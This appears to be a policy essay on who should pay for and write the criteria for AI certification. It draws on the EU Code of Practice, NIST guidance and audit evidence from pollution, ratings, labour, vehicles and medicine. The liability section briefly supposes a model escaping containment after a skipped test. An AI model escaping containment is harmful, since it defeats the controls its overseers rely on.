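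The Certification Working Group, a panel of academics and company staff, went further in *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (Schwartz Reisman Institute, Toronto, 2024). It argued that standards committees should not decide what responsible AI means, because the answer depends on a society's values and only governments have a democratic mandate to settle it. The group said that if governments don't, developers can pick whichever framework suits them, and noted that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, had already catalogued more than 170 frameworks for ethical AI.

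This argument also counts against expert panels, since a panel of professors has no more of a democratic mandate than a committee of engineers. The argument is strongest when a legislature sets the objective and the experts only work out how to meet it and test for it.

Outsiders can use public criteria to judge any certificate. Suppose an assessor certifies that a model gives no serious help with biological weapons, and public criteria call for testing the model both with and without its trained refusals. A hospital that wants to buy the model, or a judge after an accident, can ask whether the assessor did both. A university laboratory can repeat the tests.

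Public criteria could also change the assessor's incentives. In the invented renewal example, a false pass stopped being profitable once the chance of detection rose from 5% to above 8%. Public criteria make detection easier because a critic only has to show that the assessor skipped a step, not that the model is dangerous. But the critic must know what the assessor did, so this benefit depends on assessors publishing their methods.

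### Guidelines, grants and government testing

Writing guidelines is the cheapest use of public money. The experts who write them do not judge any particular model, so a developer has no verdict to try to soften. It can still lobby to weaken the text, and a weakened clause applies to every model.

Grants pay for people who do make findings. Suppose the assessor in the renewal example, which earned $1m a year from one developer, wins a public grant of $3m a year. The developer now supplies a quarter of its income instead of all, so the assessor could survive losing the contract. But honestly failing the developer still costs the assessor an expected $400,000, because the grant adds to the fee instead of replacing it. A grant-maker that wants independence should therefore forbid recipients to take money from the developers they assess. Even then, the recipient needs the developer to give it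 access, and it now has a reason to please the grant-maker.

When government staff do the testing, the developer pays no fee, and a legislature can give the staff a legal right of access that no charity has. Their independence then depends on their budget and on the politicians who oversee them.

In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on technology policy, recommended more federal support for independent auditing, such as education, research funding, prizes, datasets and computing power. It was responding to people who had commented on its plans and warned that auditors could be captured by the companies that hire them. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) also recommended that the government build its own capacity to test, as a backstop in case private auditors did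 poor work.

NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024) called for guidelines on what an audit should cover and for auditors to disclose their methods and their criteria for independence. NTIA wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute. It also wanted agencies to require audits of high-risk systems, perhaps after a delay because there were too few auditors. A footnote mentioned charging companies fees as another source of money, without endorsing it.

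Much of this programme depended on an administration that left office ten months later. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the AI Safety Institute became CAISI that June. Since then, legislators have done more to require audits than to fund them publicly. Illinois now requires annual audits, and the FRONTIER Act would require them nationally, but the Act creates no public budget for the IVOs that would do the hardest work.

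The Certification Working Group asked governments to hire experts who could oversee certifiers, and to fund research on how to verify AI systems. It expected private firms to do the certifying in line with public objectives, and suggested that governments license or approve those firms. Its contributors included staff of Ernst & Young and Armilla, which sell assurance services, and Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the theory of regulatory markets. California and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have since chosen broadly similar licensing schemes.

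*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), published in Europe by the think tank interface, urges the EU and its member states to create a market for outside assessment through competitions, grants and other funding. It also calls for the EU to accredit assessors and for governments to expand their own testing.

A little money followed. Later in 2025 the Commission put out a tender worth about €9m for outside help with evaluating AI risks, and the UK promised an £11m fund for developing new methods and tools in its 2025 roadmap on AI assurance. The British fund should make assessors better at their work, but it doesn't replace the fees their clients pay them.

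### How Europe wrote its Code of Practice

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, organised the drafting of the code.

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited academics and other independent experts to apply to chair four working groups. The AI Office chose 13 people as chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Applicants could not have any financial or other interest that might affect their independence, and they had to declare any indirect interests. The AI Office did not pay the chairs and vice-chairs, although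 the work required weekly meetings and some intensive periods over most of a year, with a contractor handling logistics.

About 1,000 participants could attend online meetings and comment on each draft. The chairs received 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Developers could take part in all of this, and the AI Office also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs in every round. But the chairs wrote the text, and developers had no vote on it.

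The text changed a good deal. The call had included plans for "key performance indicators" to measure how well a developer met its commitments. The third draft dropped them and strengthened the reporting duties instead. That draft also had 16 safety and security commitments for the most powerful models, while the final version has ten. The lower number doesn't prove the Code became weaker, since several commitments can be merged into one.

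Third-party assessment was among the most disputed subjects. Soder and Oueslati wanted it to be the default, exempting only developers that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. They argued that tests of general-purpose models leave the tester a lot of discretion, and that EU law already requires third-party checks on syringes and boilers. They also pointed out that a start-up building on a large company's model usually has to accept the model as offered or go without it, and can't demand a certificate the way a carmaker can from its suppliers.

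The final safety chapter is close to what they asked for. Signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The chapter's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 working days. Public experts wrote this rule, but it creates more work for evaluators whom the developers appoint.

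The chairs finished the Code on 10 July 2025, about two months late. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that it was an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which had said in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, is not on the list.

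The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its legal duties under the Act. The AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission thought well enough of the drafting method to use it again for a second code, on labelling AI-generated content.

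### Complaints about industry access

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the drafting while it was under way. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access* (Corporate Europe Observatory), is based on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, many of them anonymous. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list for the developers' workshops. Other participants mostly had to submit questions in advance through an online platform, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. They couldn't unmute themselves or comment in writing during meetings. The AI Office held a workshop for civil society only after the third draft, when, one participant recalled, officials said only minor changes were still possible.

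A Commission spokesman rejected any suggestion of "structural favouring" and said that everyone involved could contribute equally and by the same routes (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim of equal participation is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's own call, which offered the dedicated workshops only to developers.

There is a decent argument for separate workshops. Developers know things about their models that they won't discuss in front of a thousand people, and rules that no one can follow are useless. The AI Office had also planned transparency as a safeguard, for example by giving all participants the minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said participants never got them. Without minutes, a civil society group couldn't rebut what a developer had told the chairs.

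It is harder to establish whether access changed the text. Google and Microsoft both asked the chairs, in identical wording, to move large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that developers must assess to an optional list. The change appeared in the third draft. Copyright duties also became weaker. For example, developers no longer had to check datasets they got from others, only to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

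That sequence is consistent with successful lobbying but doesn't prove it. The Act defines systemic risks as ones specific to the most capable models, and a much weaker model can also discriminate against job applicants. The chairs may have found that legal argument persuasive. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need the minutes and the chairs' reasons for each change.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the drafting. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. Wavestone, the lead contractor, helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI tools and won a Microsoft partner award while working on the Code. A second contractor, Intellera, belongs to Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic now pays to place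 evaluators inside the company. The third, the think tank Centre for European Policy Studies, had Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members.

Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. With more than 300 submissions in a round, the person who decides which points go into the summary has real influence. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest, and that the important questions are whether the contractors declared them and whether the Commission checked. The AI Office could have avoided the issue by having its own staff handle the comments.

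The most serious problem came at the end, when the Commission gave a few leading US companies exclusive access to the latest text, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025). Paul Nemitz, who had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati blamed the Commission's habit of treating company signatures as the measure of success. If the Code needs signatures to look successful, companies gain leverage because they can threaten not to sign.

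This weakens the central claim for public guidelines. The chairs didn't need the companies' money, but the Commission wanted their signatures, which gave the companies some of the bargaining power they would have had as funders. The Act gave the Commission a good response to this pressure, because it could impose common rules if the Code proved inadequate, or make the Code generally valid across the EU without anyone's signature. Meta's refusal to sign also did little visible damage. A company's threat not to sign becomes weaker as officials become more willing to go ahead without it.

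### How NIST writes guidance

In a law that took effect in January 2021, Congress ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, to develop an AI Risk Management Framework. NIST employees wrote it on government salaries, and the agency adopted it in January 2023 without requiring any company to sign anything.

Companies commented and attended public workshops on the same terms as universities and charities. NIST received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations. The first draft, of March 2022, divided the qualities of trustworthy AI into technical characteristics, "socio-technical" characteristics and guiding principles. The final version replaced these three groups with a single list of seven characteristics, including safety, security and fairness. It divides the work of managing risk into four functions called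 govern, map, measure and manage.

In July 2024 NIST added a companion document on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). More than 2,500 people joined the public working group that advised on it. The April draft listed more than 400 actions an organisation could take, and the final version just over 200. The shorter list is easier to use, but its actions are voluntary, so a company can follow 40 of them and still claim to use the framework.

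The framework is voluntary, and companies lose nothing directly by ignoring it, so they have little reason to fight over what it says. That probably helps explain why its drafting drew fewer complaints about lobbying than the drafting of the EU Code. If a legislature later ties legal consequences to the framework, NIST should expect the kind of pressure the European chairs faced.

Government authors also face pressure. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity policies and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Independent chairs with fixed terms would have been harder to instruct.

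### Unpaid experts and their other employers

Volunteers cost the public nothing, but someone else pays their living expenses. The European chairs needed another income during months of demanding work. An academic might have a university salary, perhaps with research money from a technology company. Someone at a think tank might have a salary funded by a donor who owns shares in a developer. The NIST working group was open to company employees, who could volunteer during hours their employers paid for.

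The AI Office's ban on financial interests covers the worst cases, but in its call the office said only that it *might* publish the chairs' declarations. It should publish them automatically, because outsiders can't judge ties they don't know about, and chairs with nothing to hide benefit when everyone can see their declarations.

Paying the experts would be cheap. If 13 of them each worked half-time for nine months, at an assumed full-time salary of €120,000 a year, the total would be €585,000. In return, the AI Office could ask them to do no other paid work related to AI during the drafting and to wait a year before joining a developer, which it can hardly ask of volunteers. Pay would also make it possible for people to take part without an employer who can spare them.

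Company experts should explain what is technically possible, in sessions with published minutes, while people without industry ties decide what developers must do. Banning everyone with industry ties would go too far. Anthropic told NTIA that the people skilled at red-teaming work at private AI laboratories, and although Anthropic has an interest in saying so, such people are scarce elsewhere. Both the EU and NIST came close to this arrangement, though the EU did not follow through on the minutes.

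Civil society groups could write the criteria instead of the state. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024) proposes a label modelled on Fairtrade, in which industry and governments would have at most a symbolic role. But the label might rely on fees from the companies it certifies. Its owners would then earn more when more companies passed, which is the problem public money is meant to solve.

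### How guidelines gain force

Guidelines check nobody, but governments can attach consequences to them in several ways.

| Route | Who looks for a breach | What the developer can lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The government buyer | The contract | Little effect on developers that don't need government customers |
| Regulation | The regulator | Fines, or access to the market | The regulator may have too few staff |
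| Liability | The victim's lawyers | Damages | It works only after someone has been hurt |

With **procurement**, an agency writes the guideline into its contracts and asks bidders for evidence that they follow it, which needs no new law. NTIA recommended this for both suppliers and grant recipients. The Certification Working Group thought that even an informal notice from a large agency, a year or two before the requirement took effect, would encourage firms to invest in certification. It also pointed out that large companies could demand the same of their own suppliers. Procurement is less effective with a developer that has a dominant model, because an agency that needs the model may waive its own rule.

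Regulation can make following a guideline the easiest way to obey a law. In the EU, a company that follows the Code can show compliance more simply than one that invents its own methods, though according to the third draft, following the Code is not conclusive proof. Developers that break the underlying rules can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 similarly gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially following NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework.

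A guideline with legal effect can also weaken the law it is meant to implement. The Act requires developers to keep information on how much energy they used to develop a model, but a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code exempts them in some circumstances. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026), the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 and asked the Commission to clarify. The complaint concerns a small point, but it shows one advantage of public guidelines. People who think the guidelines contain a loophole can complain to an ombudsman, which they couldn't do if an industry body had written them.

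Liability could give guidelines force even where no regulator acts. After a new kind of accident, a victim suing under American law may have no established precaution to point to. A published guideline can supply one. If a developer skipped a containment test that experts had recommended and its model then escaped, the victim's lawyer could show the jury that recommendation.

Nemitz and Oueslati seem too confident that American judges will eventually punish companies for not signing the EU Code. An American court need not treat a voluntary European document as the standard of care, and a developer could follow every measure in the Code without signing it. The victim would also have to prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. A careful developer could use the same guideline in its defence. That is a fair reward if the guideline is demanding, but it also gives companies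 a reason to lobby for a weak one.

### When certification is still needed

All three routes depend on someone finding out what the developer did. That is easy if a guideline advises developers to publish a safety policy, because anyone can check the company's website for it, and a certificate would add nothing. It is harder if the guideline advises them to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, because the evidence is confidential and a buyer can't tell a thorough test from a poor one.

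A regulator with legal access could check that evidence itself, and this is more realistic than in most industries because there are few frontier developers. The European Commission can now demand access to models, but its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If ten developers had models with systemic risk, the unit would have fewer than four people for each.

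In November 2026, three non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, told EU leaders in an open letter that the AI Act's most demanding duties still rest on what developers declare about themselves. The letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as how much computing power a developer used and how its models did in evaluations. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there were and what the companies changed afterwards. If it cannot verify the answers, it has to rely on the companies to be honest.

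Certification is therefore most useful where the evidence is secret, many people rely on the result, and the regulator can't examine every case. It also needs criteria precise enough to check. Guidelines often lack these, so a certificate based on them can look stricter than it is. The Certification Working Group complained that companies were already basing formal assessments on documents, such as NIST's framework, that were not written for that purpose.

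Publicly funded experts can close that gap by turning general advice into specific questions. The Code's eighth commitment, for example, requires a developer to decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking its risks. Companies could interpret that in many ways, so the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a legal interpretation and a detailed checklist. The checklist leaves an assessor less room to be lenient than the commitment alone, and a second assessor can go through the same items and compare answers.

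Technical tests will be harder to define precisely. A checklist can require an assessor to try to make a model reveal dangerous information, but it can't easily specify how inventive the assessor must be or when it may stop. A developer that appoints its own evaluator, as the EU Code allows, can still benefit from choosing one that stops early.

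## Does the payer change the finding? Evidence from other industries

An assessor that depends on a developer has a reason to be lenient, but it may not act on it. AI certification is too new for anyone to have tested this well. In other industries, clients have paid for their own checks for decades, and researchers have measured the effects of changing who pays the checkers, who chooses them or how many competitors they have. The most convincing study is an experiment on factories in India.

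### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state pollution board. The board could fine a factory, close it or have its electricity cut off.

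The court had foreseen the conflict of interest and set rules to limit it. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three consecutive years, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the board, the auditors and the factories all considered the audits unreliable. A factory could reportedly buy an audit for $200 to $300. The average price was about $480, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory, would have cost about $800. Some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements.

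Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a two-year trial, in 2009 and 2010. It covered all 473 factories that they found subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left 240 factories under the old arrangement and moved 233, picked at random, to a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
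- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

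Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old arrangement, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported 7% of factories over the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the colleges found 59% over. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention.

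| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many factories as just within the limit.

Nine audit firms worked under both arrangements in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported higher pollution at factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come simply from recruiting more honest auditors. The estimate is less certain when it also allows for the colleges' readings. Vetting assessors may therefore not be enough for a licensing scheme, because the same firm's honesty can vary from client to client.

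Factories also polluted less under the new arrangement. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, a modest difference compared with how much readings vary between factories. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. Limiting the influence of a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

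The board rarely imposed harsh penalties for smaller violations, which is why only the worst polluters changed. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where emissions were over ten times the limit. Most factories therefore risked little from an honest report, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose.

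### Which part of the experiment worked?

The Gujarat trial combined both remedies from the renewal example in the first section. Because auditors were randomly assigned and centrally paid, they lost no business by being honest, and repeat visits made false reports more likely to be caught. Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as one package because 473 factories were too few to test each part separately. Their experiment therefore can't show that changing the payer alone would have been enough.

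The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new arrangement jumped at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy bonuses began, while those reported under the old arrangement showed no similar change. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the bonuses are the most likely cause.

There is also tentative evidence that rechecking helps even when the client still pays. After the colleges repeated an auditor's readings at one factory, that auditor reported more accurately at other factories that had hired it, apparently because it realised that its readings there might be checked too. If that is right, regulators could improve client-paid assessment without changing how assessors are paid.

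Duflo and colleagues nonetheless argue that the parts depend on one another. If a factory can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone rechecks the work. If nobody rechecks, an assigned auditor can keep the fee and skip the measurements, or take a bribe. And if the fee doesn't cover the work, even a well-meaning auditor will cut corners. This reasoning is persuasive, but the trial didn't test it.

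The trial also didn't test whether an industry that pays into a central pool would gain some influence over the people who run it, which matters for proposals to pool AI developers' money. Duflo and colleagues raised the pool's money themselves, so the factories contributed nothing and had no funding to threaten to withdraw. The trial therefore shows only what auditors do when their clients have no financial influence over them.

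The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. They put the cost of the new arrangement at roughly $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, though they call these figures tentative.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Many of Gujarat's auditors were making numbers up. Credit rating agencies do real analysis and exercise judgement, so they have more in common with AI assessors. The agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and a higher grade generally means a lower interest rate.

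Investors used to pay for bond ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P to rate the same bonds. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this period to test whether the payer affected the rating.

Jiang and colleagues compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bond. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They estimate the average increase at about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars. The comparison with Moody's rules out the possibility that bonds had simply become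 safer, because that should have raised both agencies' ratings.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too, which suggests that the fee caused the rise.

A higher rating can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. Issuers' fees may also have paid for better analysis, or issuers may have shared more information with an agency they were paying. Together, the two studies make a good case that the payer changed the finding, but their results conflict on whether the change was for the worse. Researchers had to wait for defaults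 to check the bond ratings, whereas in Gujarat a second reading could settle such a disagreement within weeks.

Ratings can also be biased when someone other than the rated company pays for them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes evidence that ratings paid for by investors favour the positions those investors already hold. An investor who owns a company's shares would rather not hear that the company is in trouble. The same could happen if customers paid for an AI model's assessment, because a bank that has just built its call centre around the model may also prefer a reassuring report.

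### Labour inspections in factories

Clothing, toy and electronics brands often have outside auditors check whether their suppliers obey rules on child labour, wages, working hours and safety. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit and sometimes the factory does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

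One study compared audits of the same factory, adjusting for factors such as the audit team's size and training. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors recorded 8% fewer violations, or about 5.9 instead of 6.5.

This effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, perhaps because a factory that paid for its audit usually couldn't shop for a more lenient auditor. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, and one company did every audit in the data. The 8% is therefore a rough guide to how much payment matters when the payer doesn't choose the auditor. If it holds more widely, taking the choice of assessor away from AI developers would do more good than having someone else pay.

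This evidence needs some caution because Short and colleagues were mainly studying the auditors' experience, training and gender, and included the payer only as one of the factors to adjust for. Nobody returned to the factories to count the violations that auditors had missed. Brands might also have made factories pay for the audits that mattered least to the brands, although the auditing company's staff said in interviews that who paid didn't depend on a factory's record or attitude.

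In the study's main findings, teams recorded 4% fewer violations when they included someone who had audited the factory before, which supports rotating auditors. Training had a larger effect than either this or who paid for the audit. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses found about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. An assessor with little skill but no financial tie to a developer could therefore miss more than a well-trained one paid by the developer.

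### Vehicle emissions tests

In New York State, private garages, dealers and petrol stations test whether cars meet pollution rules, and drivers can choose among them. The state sets the price of a test, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, and the tester earns the same whether the car passes or fails. The rules against result-based pay in the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813 are meant to achieve the same neutrality.

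But a testing station can lose more than the test fee, because drivers also pay for repairs and servicing. The owner of a recent Jeep might spend more than $2,200 on these in a year. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* that a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. A station that sells repairs has much the same conflict of interest as an assessor that hopes to sell advice.

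Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010 to see whether stations became more lenient when drivers could easily go elsewhere. The pass rate rose by 0.07 percentage points for each additional station within a fifth of a mile. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra rival turned about one failure in 100 into a pass. The effect was slightly larger after they adjusted for mileage, make, model and area.

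Stations in busy areas might differ in other ways, so the researchers looked for cases where competition shouldn't matter. They found 442 stations that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars and utility vans, and had no outside customers to lose. Having rivals nearby didn't make these stations more lenient. It also made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less inclined to switch stations after a failure.

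New stations responded most strongly to competition. With no rivals nearby, they were slightly stricter than established stations, but each extra rival raised their pass rate about four times as much as it raised that of established stations. Almost all AI assessors are also new firms that need clients. Regulatory markets, as Hadfield and Clark propose them, depend on competition to improve assessors' methods, but this study shows that competition can make tests more lenient when customers want to pass, even though the public wants accurate results.

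Government checks on the stations reduced the danger but didn't remove it. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, with at least one at every station. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Competition still affected results during those years, so revoking licences does not fully solve the problem of customers shopping around.

Making the test harder to cheat was more effective. A car's computer has several indicators that show whether it has run long enough since its last reset to detect faults. A mechanic could hide a fault by resetting the computer shortly before the test. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators not yet ready, but newer cars were allowed only one, which made it harder to hide a fault this way. Competition clearly raised the pass rate for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones, even though the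 same stations tested both and the same drivers paid. This supports writing AI safety requirements that leave assessors little room to be lenient, where the subject allows it.

### Company money in medical research

Even a strict test can mislead if the company chose what to test. Medicine has the longest record on this, because drug companies pay for many of the trials doctors rely on. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The review covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

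Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

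The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. An inspector using a checklist would have found little wrong with them.

A sponsor can get a favourable result in other ways. The reviewers' list, reported in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), includes how the sponsor frames the question, designs the study, analyses the data and selects which results to publish. For example, a company might compare its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's, which would make the comparison unfair even if every step of the trial were carried out carefully and honestly.

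Some of the difference in results could have an innocent explanation. Trials are expensive, and companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. But choosing a promising drug shouldn't lead researchers to overstate their results, so this doesn't explain the review's other finding, that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with the studies' own results.

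*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that independent animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, measured larger benefits than industry-sponsored ones. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. With so few studies, the gap in conclusions could be due to chance, but the measurements went against the usual pattern, so industry money doesn't always inflate the measured benefits.

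Mixed funding may make findings slightly more independent. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that also had other funding. The gap between trials with and without an author who worked in industry was similar. Companies may bring in outside money and authors for different kinds of trial from those they run alone, so these gaps don't prove that either makes the findings more independent.

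An AI developer could similarly get an accurate but misleading report by letting an assessor test freely whether its model helps with biological weapons, but leaving cyberattacks out of the contract. Paying the assessor from a common fund wouldn't prevent this if the developer still set the scope of the tests. The omission would also be hard to detect by reviewing the assessor's procedures, which may be excellent.

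### Enron and the reforms of 2002

The most famous failure of an outside check paid for by the company under review was Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron. Congress responded by rewriting the auditing rules, but companies still paid their own auditors. Enron, a Texas energy company that had hidden debts and overstated its profits, went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had earned about $25m from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27m from other work for it, much of it consulting.

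Enron's fees came to less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the 10% or 15% limits on one client's share of fees would not have caught the problem. Enron mattered much more to Andersen's Houston office and to the partners who handled the account, a dependence that a firm-wide percentage can hide.

Andersen's clients left over the scandal, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice after its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

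The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, bars auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. More than a decade later, Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* judged that this part of the system seemed to be working. It contrasted auditors with rating agencies, which still sold other services. In 2015 Moody's made $1.2bn from other services, on top of $2.3bn from ratings.

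The Act also requires the partner leading an audit to hand it over after five years. The labour audits suggest this should help, since returning auditors recorded fewer violations. But the accounting firm can keep the client indefinitely, and a new partner has the same commercial reason to please it. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported requiring companies to change audit firms, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

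Congress also created the PCAOB, the levy-funded overseer that Kalkar and colleagues cite as a precedent for their AI fund. It decides who may audit public companies, inspects the largest audit firms every year and others at least every three years, and can investigate and fine them. Its inspectors play a similar role to the engineering colleges in Gujarat, but they mostly review the auditors' files instead of repeating the whole audit.

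Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a company still chooses and pays its auditor, but a committee of independent directors makes the choice instead of the managers whose work is being audited. The White House accord gives AI companies' independent board committees a weaker role. They receive the auditor's reports, but the accord doesn't require them to appoint the auditor.

It is hard to tell how well these reforms have worked, because they reached American public companies at roughly the same time and left no comparison group like the 240 factories in Gujarat. The absence of another Enron is encouraging, but such frauds were also rare before 2002. The reforms are a good model for supervising client-paid auditors, but they are weak evidence that supervision makes it unimportant who pays.

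### When client-paid checks work

Client-paid checking can work reasonably well when users would notice a bad report. The study of investor-paid ratings described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found less bias where the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Those investors could do some of the analysis themselves, so a distorted rating was less likely to fool them.

Some clients also value honesty. In a related paper on Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in a market where false reports were common. They think reputation works better when there are only a few large audit firms, because each has more future business to lose. But they add that American experience suggests reputation isn't enough without a regulator. Andersen is an obvious example, because the firm as a whole had every reason to protect its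 name, but the people who dealt with Enron had different incentives.

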